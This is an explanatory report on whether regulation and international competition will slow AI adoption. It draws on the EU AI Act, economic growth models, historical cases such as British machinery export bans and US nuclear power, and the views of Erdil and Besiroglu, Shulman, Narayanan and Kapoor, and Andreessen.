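# Will regulation and international competition slow the adoption of advanced AI?

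## What it means to slow the adoption of AI

The adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) is its use by firms, governments and people. Governments can slow adoption by licensing AI products, forbidding some uses of them, or restricting the chips on which they run. But governments also expect AI to bring economic growth and military strength, and a country that restricts it may fall behind a rival that does not. Economists, forecasters and officials disagree about which pressure will be stronger, and so about whether regulation will delay the adoption of advanced AI for decades, for a few years or hardly at all.

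Some governments face pressure both to regulate AI and to compete with other countries. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump told CBS in November 2026, "I don't mind guardrails," but worried that regulation could leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, where he claimed AI companies face no comparable limits. China does have such limits, even as it promotes the use of AI. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, sets targets for the spread of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. In the same plan, the cabinet orders improvements to the country's systems of security assessment and official filing for AI.

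The European Commission argues that rules can speed up adoption. Its *Scope and objectives*, a set of official answers about the EU's AI Act, attributes slower uptake to a lack of trust and presents the law as a remedy. If the Commission is right, a rule's strictness alone is not enough to predict its effect on adoption.

### Development, deployment and adoption

Development is the research and training that produce a new AI model. Deployment makes a finished model available for use, for instance by selling access to it. Adoption can come years after both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors.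 Of these steps, only approval is regulation in the strict sense, and hospitals would need time for integration and training under any law.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a "deployer" as a person or body that uses an AI system in its work. A bank that buys and runs a credit-scoring tool is therefore a deployer under EU law, although in this report's terms it is adopting AI.

A rule can slow one stage of AI development or use without slowing the others. If a government banned the training of any model larger than today's, firms could go on installing existing models, and adoption might rise for years. If it barred AI from courtrooms, developers would lose some customers but could continue their research. If it stopped the public release of frontier models, the most capable models existing at a given time, their makers could still use them in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI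 Regulation* (2026) points out that when companies use their best systems for AI research, decisions that no outsider can inspect set the pace of later products. The paper also notes that current rules exempt "research" and regulate "deployment" without a clear line between them, so a model that its maker uses in-house every day may escape the obligations entirely. A ban on release could therefore slow the public's adoption while development continued, perhaps at a faster pace.

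### How governments can slow AI

Some measures act on development, such as capping large training runs or making them more expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, suggest that governments could enforce such limits for some time on runs above roughly 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps computers perform), because training at that scale leaves a large physical footprint. A threshold can also trigger duties without banning the model. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train normally has extra duties to assess and reduce risks.

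Copyright law can limit the data available for training AI models. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect copyright holders' decisions to exclude their works from data mining, and to publish a summary of their training material. A stricter law could keep providers from using much of that material.

Governments can also restrict compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model. Export controls require a government licence before goods such as chips go to foreigners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these controls can affect both development and deployment abroad. At home, officials can refuse permits for data centres. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that many American communities are already trying to block data centres, with complaints including the effects on farmland, water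 and electricity bills.

Requiring approval before release can delay deployment. The AI Act has rules for high-risk systems, meaning AI used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or policing, or built into regulated products. Before selling a program that sorts job applications, for example, the provider must show that the program meets standards for accuracy, data quality and human oversight. An independent body must check some systems, and its queue can add to the wait.

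Other measures apply directly to users of AI. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons such as monitoring a pilot for tiredness. It also imposes duties that are milder than bans. A bank may score loan applicants with AI, but it must put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the system and inform the applicants. Liability can slow adoption even without rules specific to AI. A hospital that would have to pay for a machine's wrong diagnosis may keep a doctor on every case, and Erdil and Besiroglu list fear of liability among the reasons people may refuse to let AI work unsupervised on tasks it could do alone.

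### Delay, a lower ceiling and restraint

People who expect regulation to "slow" AI may have different outcomes in mind. A delay means adoption starts later or rises more slowly but still reaches the same level. A lower ceiling means adoption levels off at a lower level and stays there, because some users or uses remain shut out. Restraint means a feasible technology is left unbuilt or unused for a long time because of law, norms or choice.

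A single proposal can combine delay and restraint. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). This pause would be a delay, provided the rules do arrive. The bill would also attempt restraint by permanently banning artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

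The difference is easiest to see on a curve. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as they approach their final level, which gives a graph of their use the shape of an S. A classic case is hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers took up from the 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-curves to the records of each region with the logistic function, which needs only three numbers:

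A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here A(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by time t. K is the ceiling that this share eventually approaches. The midpoint t0 is the date when adoption reaches half of K, and r sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Hybrid corn was adopted late in some areas and only partially in others. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, dated the start of adoption in an area to the year hybrids covered 10% of its corn land. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936 and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948, largely because good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Use reached nearly 100% in most of the Corn Belt but levelled off at roughly 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land.

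The following numbers are invented to illustrate how the outcomes differ. Suppose that without new rules 90% of firms would eventually use advanced AI (K = 90%), that r = 0.8 per year, and that the midpoint falls in 2028. Use in 2030 is then 90 / (1 + exp(−0.8 × 2)) = 90 / 1.20, or about 75%.

| Invented case | What changes | Use in 2030 | Use in 2036 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | nothing | 75% | 90% | 90% |
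| Two-year delay | t0 = 2030 | 45% | 89% | 90% |
| Slower rise | r = 0.4, same start | 40% | 81% | 90% |
| Lower ceiling | K = 60% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Lasting restraint | K = 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

(In the slower case use passes 10% in the same year as it would without new rules, which puts the midpoint in the second half of 2030.)

In 2030 adoption is lower on the delayed path (45%) than on the capped one (50%), so a comparison in that year alone would make the delay look like the harsher policy. By 2036 the delayed path has almost caught up with the path without rules, while the capped one has stopped at 60%. The two-year delay reduces total use by the equivalent of 1.8 years of use by every firm (0.9 × 2), and never by more. The cap eventually reduces it by 0.3 of a year for every year the cap lasts, and its total reduction overtakes the delay's in about 2034.

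A delay can also look like restraint. If the midpoint of adoption is in 2058, use in 2036 is practically zero, just as it would be under a permanent ban that everyone obeyed. An observer could not distinguish the two from the first decade of data.

Griliches traced the curve's start, speed and ceiling to separate causes, and these carry over to regulation fairly well. The start depended on when seed producers brought a suitable product to an area, while the speed and ceiling depended on how much farmers gained by switching. By analogy, a rule on training or release would mostly move the start. A duty on users would make AI less profitable and so slow the rise. It could also lower the ceiling by eliminating the profit for firms with little to gain. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, already struggle with the cost of fitting AI into their operations, according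 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed compliance cost might well burden them most.

Ceilings can also move, as Griliches expected them to when better hybrids came along. An AI model good enough to repay the cost of compliance could have the same effect. Improvements in the product don't automatically lift an outright ban, although each one increases the benefits lost by keeping it.

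Adoption figures depend on what is counted. If nine in ten firms use AI, but only to draft letters, adoption is 90% when measured by the share of firms using AI but very low when measured by the share of work done with it. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that China's plan gives no guidance on how officials will measure the "penetration" of AI.

### Competition between firms and between states

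Competition works against all these measures, but rivalry between firms is a different problem from rivalry between states. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to other developers. Firms that only use AI also face this pressure, since a bank or a factory will adopt AI sooner if it sees competitors benefit. A national government can ease the fear of slowing down first by binding every company in its territory at once.

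This may help explain why heads of rival companies can back a slowdown together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, publicly agreed, as Superville and Tang report. When a reporter asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down, he pointed instead to the rivalry with China, saying that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins."

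No authority above states can bind them as a government binds firms. A state that restricts AI on its own can lose investment to a regulatory haven, a jurisdiction that gains by permitting what others restrict. It may also fear for its security, and the AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The American version of the problem is the title of a 2026 discussion among experts at Brookings, a Washington think tank: *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*

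People who have thought about that problem hold three main views. Some think competition will override regulation, because the firms and states that hold back stand to lose too much. Erdil and Besiroglu defend a version of this view that allows for some delay. Others expect rules to slow AI for decades, because governments and the public would rather fall behind than accept the risks of moving fast. Still others think rival states can agree to slow down together, provided they have adequate verification, meaning ways to check that the others are keeping the agreement.

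## The case that competition will defeat regulation

Those who expect competition to defeat regulation begin with how much a country could lose by restricting AI. A government can tolerate the loss if AI is one more useful technology, but if AI can do nearly all the work that people do, restricting it could mean giving up an economy many times larger. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a gain that large plausible, and their argument about regulation depends on it.

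They define "explosive growth" as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, about ten times the usual growth of today's rich economies. They argue that AI could cause such growth by removing an old limit on investment. A company can use its profits to build another factory, but not to build more workers. If AI could replace workers, the company could build those too, and the profits they earned would pay for more.

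In one of their models, growth depends on the share of output that a society invests (s) and on the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work (c). The growth rate is proportional to s / c^0.7, and it passes 30% a year when

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate c at about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a best guess at the computing speed of a human brain. A society that invested 20% of its output, as Western countries often have, would then reach 30% growth.

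Keeping AI out of some jobs would not eliminate this gain. Suppose the law reserves a fraction f of all tasks for people, and AI does the rest. The reserved tasks become bottlenecks, and a negative number ρ describes how badly a shortage of one task holds up the others. Output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). With a quarter of tasks reserved and severe bottlenecks (ρ = −2), output still grows eightfold. Cutting the reserved share to a tenth would raise the factor to 32, so a partial ban would leave a strong incentive to relax it. The formula assumes almost unlimited AI labour on the open tasks, which Erdil and Besiroglu admit can exaggerate the gain.

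### Why limits would be hard to keep

Military advantage adds to the economic incentive. Erdil and Besiroglu expect that any global effort to slow AI will be imperfect once better AI becomes a matter of national security. A government that kept to a limit while its rival broke it could lose security as well as income.

They grant that AI is easier to regulate than it was a decade earlier, because developing it now takes so much data and compute. They also think that large, visible failures of AI systems could frighten governments into acting. But a limit on large training runs would weaken as training came to need less compute. They cite one estimate that the compute needed to train image-recognition software to a given performance halves every 16 months. Their own estimate is nine months, with a wide margin of error.

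Suppose a government bans training runs above 10^27 FLOP to keep out models of a certain ability. If those rates held for AI in general, developers could train an equally able model ten years later with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at the slower rate, or 10^23 at the faster one. Each calculation would also cost about a sixteenth as much if chip prices kept halving every two and a half years. To keep the same models out, the government would have to lower its threshold by a factor of 180 to 10,000, and inspectors would have to find far smaller computers. Erdil and Besiroglu point to the human brain as proof that human-level performance needs no more energy or data than a person uses. If training AI ever needed so little energy and data, regulators would have to monitor very small training runs all over the world.

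They think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, and they define "unlikely" as a probability of 10 to 33%. This claim covers several decades, so a delay of ten or even twenty years would be consistent with it, and they say that regulation may delay AI's economic effects. Even if AI can do nearly all work, they rate explosive growth by 2100 only "about as likely as not".

### Nuclear weapons as a comparison

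Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. Governments have had some success negotiating over nuclear weapons but have not stopped their spread. A country that gives up nuclear power can buy its electricity elsewhere, but one that gives up a decisive weapon may be powerless against those that keep it. AI would offer a military advantage comparable to that of nuclear weapons and far greater economic value than nuclear energy.

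The independent researcher Carl Shulman makes the same comparison in a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any mental task people can.) He says every major power either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them, because nothing else offered the same capability.

His mention of allies complicates the comparison. Most states have never built a nuclear weapon, partly because some could rely on an ally for protection. If AI followed the same pattern, a few powers would adopt its most dangerous forms and most countries would not, which would slow adoption considerably. That outcome is less likely for AI because countries also have an economic reason to adopt it. A country without missiles can be protected by an ally's, but its income would not automatically rise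 because an ally had AI workers.

### Britain's bans on exporting machinery

Erdil and Besiroglu have few historical precedents to draw on, since few earlier technologies could have raised output tenfold. Their main example is Britain's bans on taking the technology of the Industrial Revolution abroad. By their account, skilled workers, machines and blueprints left the country illegally from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the bans did not meaningfully slow the technology's spread. They rely on *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977), a historian's study of the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the policy. The study concluded that the bans became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce.

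*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major British acts against the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery between 1695 and 1799. These laws had some force. *Artisans Abroad* (Bensimon, 2023) reports that a recruiter who lured workers overseas could face a £500 fine and a year in prison, and that artisans who left could lose their nationality and property. It cites the historian J. R. Harris, who found that French industrial spies feared arrest and that the authorities sometimes caught the workers the spies had recruited. Yet Harris also counted about 1,000 skilled workers and manufacturers who left Britain and settled in France between 1710 and 1800. One of them, John Holker, introduced the spinning jenny there.

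The Board of Trade made limited efforts at enforcement until about 1807 and then largely gave up, decades before the final repeal. In 1824 a committee of the House of Commons found it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop determined artisans from leaving, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Parliament ended the ban on emigration that year but kept controls on machinery, and the Board decided which machines to license. Between 1825 and 1843 it received 2,098 applications and refused only 10%. Parliament freed the machinery trade entirely in 1843.

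Exporters who did not want to ask for permission could pay a smuggler, who in 1824 charged 15 to 20% to bring a machine to northern France. That was a small price for the technology of the time. A lacemaker made five meshes a minute by hand, while the bobbin-net machine John Heathcoat patented in 1809 made 1,000. Three Nottingham lacemakers reputedly smuggled one to Calais in 1816, and by the 1830s the French industry was competing with Nottingham's. This supports Erdil and Besiroglu's central point that a ban becomes less effective as the gain from breaking it grows.

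The bans could not keep the machines in Britain for good, but it is harder to say whether they delayed the spread of machinery. Bensimon estimates that British ironmaking was probably some 35 years ahead of French around 1817, so the technology had spread slowly, though wars and a shortage of skills could account for much of that gap. Jeremy describes a spinning machine that reached Philadelphia in 1783, where a mechanic tried to assemble it and failed. Bensimon also notes that nobody has studied systematically how officials applied the acts.

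Parliament repealed the restrictions on exporting machinery partly because they were futile, but also because free-trade ideas had gained ground, foreign workshops were building better machines, and British machine-makers wanted the business. Competition therefore influenced lawmakers through an industry that was losing sales. In an 1826 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, a member described manufacturers who had received orders worth £20,000 and could not fill them.

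The case is also a limited guide to AI because Britain tried to stop its rivals from using the machines but never restrained its own use of them. The bans are therefore better evidence about export controls on chips than about whether a country would keep a profitable technology from its own firms.

### Shulman's regulatory haven

Shulman argues that self-restraint would fail if even one country refused to hold back. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he imagines AI that can do skilled work, now worth $100 an hour or more, on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. The electricity would cost less than a cent an hour. With robots to do the physical work, an economy using such AI could grow faster than any before it.

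If the United States banned the construction this would take, the United Arab Emirates could permit it and raise its income a hundredfold. The UAE has already built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by offering business a favourable environment. Investment would move to the UAE, which would build up its own industry first, then expand into its trading partners' territory, and later into the oceans and space. Other governments would see the resulting wealth and military strength and loosen their own rules.

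Much depends on whether the haven can serve the whole world. Shulman contrasts AI with nuclear power and genetically modified crops, where a few permissive countries could not capture most of the benefit and countries that abstained did not risk military defeat.

A lead in AI could also widen over time. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought, explains why. Two economies growing at the same constant rate keep the same relative sizes, but if growth rates keep rising, the country that starts first pulls further ahead. In an invented example, one economy's output is 1 / (T − t), which rises faster and faster as the date t approaches T, and a second economy follows the same path one year later. The leader is 10% larger ten years before T, twice as large one year before, and eleven times as large about five weeks before. No real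 economy could follow this curve to its end, but following even part of it would turn a short head start into a large advantage.

Shulman thinks a slowdown is still possible. If the great powers could agree on ways to limit their fear that a rival will suddenly gain a military advantage, he says, "you could see a significant slowdown." He has "reasonable hope" that the world would avoid the fastest possible pace, and suggests that even people who favour rapid growth might prefer an economy that doubles every year to one that doubles every month. He doubts that an agreement would restrict growth much more than that, partly because voters would want the cures that further progress could bring. Countries would also have to trust one another, since each could cite its own safety as a reason to keep up with the fastest.

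### Who feels the incentive

Officials who block a product that would have made the country richer personally lose nothing, but they may lose their jobs if they approve one that kills people. The size of the potential economic gains might therefore have little influence on the people who write and apply the rules.

Shulman replies that others would feel it. A local government that permits building collects revenue from it, and voters who watch incomes multiply abroad will demand the same at home. National leaders, who can overrule an agency, would fear for their country's position. This is a good answer once another country is visibly ahead. Before then, the gain is only a forecast, while the people who lose jobs to AI or are harmed in accidents it causes can be identified. The argument therefore supports a long delay followed by a hurried change of policy at least as well as it supports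 rules that never take hold.

### What a haven needs

To build an AI economy, a haven needs chips, electricity and safety from attack as well as permissive laws, and it depends on a handful of suppliers for the most advanced chips. Shulman himself points out that the Netherlands leads in the lithography machines needed to make those chips, and that American export controls depend heavily on Dutch cooperation. The United States and a few partners could therefore try to cut off a small haven's supply of compute. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *AI Regulation Haven*, Argentina's government proposed in 2026 to combine lighter AI rules with a new legal form for non-human corporations. Argentina would still need to obtain the chips if it passed such a law.

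Forethought concluded that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, "but only if it was trying hard to do so". The analysis deliberately set aside the possibility that rivals would intervene by force. One reader discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the web forum LessWrong thought that even a small nation with a sizeable head start could outgrow the rest of the world, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Those conditions are much harder for a country like the Emirates to meet than for the United States or China.

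If only a great power can be a haven, fewer governments have to agree to close the route, and Shulman's concession becomes more important. But a number of chips too small to train a frontier model today might be enough to train an equally capable one in ten years, so a blockade of small havens would have to become tighter every year. The smugglers of Calais showed that a technology can get through without enforcement collapsing if buyers can afford the surcharge.

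### If AI is less productive than expected

The incentive shrinks quickly if AI workers cost more or do less than assumed. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a high estimate of the brain's computing speed is ten times their best guess, which would raise the cost of an AI worker to $150,000. In their model, a society that invests 20% of its output would then grow by about 6% a year (30% × 10^(−0.7)), before accounting for machines wearing out. That is still fast for a rich country, but it would not leave a rival that waited a few years helpless.

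They answer that hardware keeps getting cheaper. At the rate they cite, prices fall tenfold in a little over eight years, so even if the higher estimate is right, the boom might only be delayed. They also concede that governments will find AI easier to regulate if it proves less valuable. Competition is therefore most likely to defeat regulation when AI is most powerful. There is much less reason to expect this if AI raises growth by only a percentage point or two.

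### Whether winning the race would bring dominance

Some critics dispute the military step. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that weapons research has usually brought only a temporary advantage, because other capable countries soon built the same weapons. It also argues that the AI race, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line. If so, a cautious country could move second without falling permanently behind. But it would catch up by adopting the technology itself, so this objection suggests that countries could delay adoption, but gives little reason to expect lasting restraint. The objection also depends on the follower having time to copy, and accelerating growth might leave too little.

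China has at least once accepted slower AI progress in the near term despite its rivalry with the United States. When Washington approved limited exports of the H200, an AI chip better than those Chinese firms could buy at home, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, as another Lawfare article reports. The aim was to create demand for Chinese chips. The author takes this as a sign that China is not sprinting towards AGI. Beijing could equally be preparing for a longer contest, since a country that fears an embargo has good reason to develop its own suppliers.

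Other critics think that governments that abandon safeguards to win will make themselves less secure. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that a race without guardrails endangers everyone in it. The economist Kenneth Rogoff (2026), writing after a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, agrees that winning would matter little if it created hazards that no country could contain. These arguments are about what governments should do, so competition could still defeat regulation even if the critics are right. Abiri reports that many policymakers worldwide have accepted the bargain since 2022, which supports that prediction. The prediction would be weaker if leaders came to believe the critics. Erdil and Besiroglu also accept that if AI became so unsafe that its own users expected to lose by it, they would have reason to slow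 down without a treaty.

### A stronger claim in 2025

The two economists have since put the case more firmly. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that agents able to replace human labour completely "will inevitably be created", because they will be so much more useful than tools that only assist people. They see the only real choice as whether to hasten the change or wait for others to bring it about. By then the three had a commercial interest in automating work. Fortune reported that they were joining Mechanize, a start-up founded for that purpose, and the essay appeared on the company's website.

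Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but "inevitably" is a much stronger word than the 2023 paper used, which allowed up to a one-in-three chance that regulation would block explosive growth. Both claims could be true, since governments could restrict the use of such agents for decades after someone built them. Predicting widespread adoption therefore requires the earlier argument about incentives as well as the essay's claim about invention. And a country has to choose between hastening the change and waiting for others only while those others are free to go ahead. An agreement among the great powers would change that.

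## The case that rules will slow AI for decades

AI could spread slowly even if no country bans it and states never agree to hold it back. Every rich country has laws about who may treat a patient, represent a client in court or certify a bridge, most of which long predate modern AI. If AI must get past these rules one profession and one product at a time, adoption could take decades however capable the models become.

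### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over several decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in AI models does not bring an equally sudden change in the economy.

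Safety limits how fast AI can spread in work where mistakes do serious harm. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this give regulators a reason to demand long trials. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) supervision of medical devices as ways to enforce safety limits, and they predict that AI will keep spreading slowly in high-stakes work.

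The law explains only part of the delay the two authors expect. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it, not because of regulation. Fortune (2026) places them in a "patient" camp that expects adoption to take decades because of gaps in AI's abilities, made-up answers and the difficulty of fitting AI into firms. If these are the main obstacles, adoption will be slow under any law.

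The two authors have kept to their view. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they replied to critics in September 2025 that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not holding it back, while "the actual bottlenecks prove resistant due to regulation or other external constraints." They admitted that the whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they again listed regulation among the obstacles that delay the economic effects of new AI abilities. They oppose "extraordinary" measures such as licences for releasing models, so their forecast of slow adoption does not depend on such measures.

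Their newest evidence comes from programming. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe much office work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, in which AI compresses only the middle. They see no mass layoffs among software engineers, who face few regulatory barriers, and infer that most other professions are safer still. But this is evidence about jobs. They describe the adoption of AI in software as exceptionally rapid, which suggests that it can spread quickly where no licence or approval stands in the way. (Software is also easier to test than a diagnosis, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.)

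### How rules keep people in the task

A professional licence reserves certain tasks for the people who hold it. In the United States, rules against the unauthorised practice of law restrict who may give legal advice. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) warn in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that these rules may keep consumers from using what AI can already do. Replying to a reader of AI as Normal Technology, they added that bar associations could sue OpenAI or Anthropic for breaking the rules and might win. They still expect AI to reduce the cost of simple jobs such as drafting a will.

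Product approval applies to the machine rather than the person using it. A company that sells diagnostic software may have to prove to the FDA that it works, and faster computers do not shorten the time it takes to see how patients fare. Even after approval, fear of liability can keep a doctor involved. Procurement rules typically require public bodies to specify what they want, invite bids and check the supplier before buying anything. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

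These obstacles overlap. Medicine has malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation, and repealing one would leave the others in force. But none of them stops doctors from using AI to transcribe notes, so almost every clinic could use AI while each diagnosis still required a doctor.

Groups that benefit from such rules have good reason to defend them. For example, if a rule that reserved a service for 100,000 professionals cost 100 million households $100 a year each, the total would be $10 billion a year, or $100,000 per professional. Few households would campaign to save $100, but the professionals would pay for lobbyists.

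Governments may also regulate AI earlier in its history than they did the internet. In *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI*, James Pethokoukis presents an argument by the law professor Eric Goldman, who notes that American officials largely held back from regulating the internet in the 1990s. AI, by contrast, has arrived after decades of frightening films and during a backlash against technology companies, and large developers may welcome rules that burden smaller rivals. Goldman expects compliance costs to leave a few powerful firms, whose power then prompts more regulation. That would probably make AI more expensive and less varied, but a few large firms could still sell it to everyone, so the loop alone does not imply low adoption.

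### Andreessen's claim that AI is already illegal

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (2023) that "AI is already illegal for most of the economy". His evidence is a chart of American prices, in which televisions, toys and other lightly regulated goods have become cheaper while health care, education and housing have become more expensive. He concludes that regulation keeps technology out of these three sectors. He predicts that as their prices rise and other prices fall, they will take up a growing share of the economy, eventually approaching 99%.

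Andreessen's *Followup To Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* argues that established firms fear new technology more than any other change, so they lobby officials to block it in the name of consumer protection. He deplores this but concludes that most jobs are safe "regardless of how good AI gets."

Andreessen has repeated the argument since. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, he said that doctors' licences and teachers' unions could in effect outlaw AI health care and AI education. In October 2025 he said that job losses would come far more slowly than people feared because so many American jobs are licensed, unionised or in the civil service (Burleigh, 2025, *Billionaire investor Marc Andreessen says AI destroying jobs and making everyone poor*). By January 2026, in *The real AI boom hasn’t even started yet* (2026), he said that AI now really works, but he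 still thought it wrong to expect it simply to spread across the world.

"Illegal" is an exaggeration. Only a little over a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, and much of what they do, such as paperwork, doesn't require one. The price chart is also weak evidence. Wages in teaching and nursing have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so even without regulation, these services become relatively more expensive whenever productivity grows faster in other industries. The newsletter Understanding AI attributes computers' small effect on health care, education and housing to the complexity of the physical world, which it says technologists underestimate. Andreessen identifies a real source of resistance, but the chart cannot show how much that resistance slowed progress.

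People can also get around licensing rules by taking advice from AI. Andreessen believes ChatGPT is already a better doctor than most people's own, but "it can't be your doctor." Patients can still follow its advice for anything that does not need a prescription or an operation. Licensing therefore protects professionals from competition much better in work that needs their sign-off than in giving advice.

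### How much would reserved tasks hold back?

Erdil and Besiroglu's bottleneck formula, f^((1−ρ)/ρ), gives a rough estimate of how much output rises when the law reserves some tasks for people. Here f is the reserved share of tasks, and ρ sets how severe the bottlenecks are. At ρ = −1, output rises by a factor of 1/f². They built the formula for tasks that AI cannot do cheaply, so applying it to legally reserved tasks extends their model, but the arithmetic is the same because only people do the tasks in either case.

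With that value, production works like a job of ten equally long steps done one after another. If AI does nine of them instantly, the job takes a tenth of the time. The people who used to do those nine steps can then help with the last one, making it ten times faster again, so output rises 100-fold.

The second tenfold gain requires people to change tasks, and licences restrict such changes. If nobody could move into the reserved tasks, the same model would give a factor of f^(1/ρ), or 1/f at ρ = −1.

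| Share of tasks reserved (f) | Rise in output if workers can move | Rise in output if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 30% | 11-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 50% | 4-fold | 2-fold |

Annual growth also depends on how long the rise takes. Over 30 years, a fourfold rise is growth of 4.7% a year and a twofold rise is 2.3%, which would look ordinary in many countries. Even a hundredfold rise would be about 17% a year, well short of the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

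None of these figures is a forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu take their plausible range for ρ, from −1.2 to −0.14, from a study of how well machines substitute for workers in the American economy. Courts and hospitals could be worse bottlenecks than that range implies. Nobody knows f. AI labour will also be limited, and if it added only nine times the existing labour to each task, output could rise at most tenfold even with no tasks reserved. The model also assumes that reserved tasks take people as long as before. If the law requires only a signature, and a doctor can approve an AI diagnosis in a minute, the effective f could be tiny.

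Under this formula, reducing the reserved share from 50% to 40% raises the factor from 4 to about 6, while reducing it from 20% to 10% raises it from 25 to 100. The pressure to open the last protected tasks would therefore be much stronger than the pressure to open the first. But if pay follows scarcity, nearly all income in this model goes to the people who do the reserved tasks, because everything else is almost free. These people would lose the most from reform, and they would have most of the money available to fight it.

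### Nuclear power

Supporters of this view most often cite nuclear power in the United States. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, blames the shortfall on a "regulatory ratchet", in which requirements accumulate and seldom go away. No reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023, although utilities finished some older projects, including one in Tennessee that took from 1973 to 2016.

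The third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia ended the gap. Its owners started building it in 2013 and a fourth soon after. They expected the pair to cost about $14 billion and to be running by 2017, but finished them in 2023 and 2024 for about $35 billion. That is roughly $16,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including interest. The cheapest American reactors of around 1970 cost about $1,000 per kilowatt before interest, in 2010 dollars.

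Regulation's share of the increase is disputed. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered changes to half-built plants, so builders had to redo work while interest on their loans mounted. But growth in electricity demand had already slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities were cancelling orders before the accident. Interest rates then rose above 10%, which hurts any project that takes a decade to earn money. Vogtle used a new reactor design whose supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. France has a different regulator, yet its Flamanville 3 reactor took 17 years and cost about four times the original estimate. South Korea built reactors far more cheaply by repeating standard designs.

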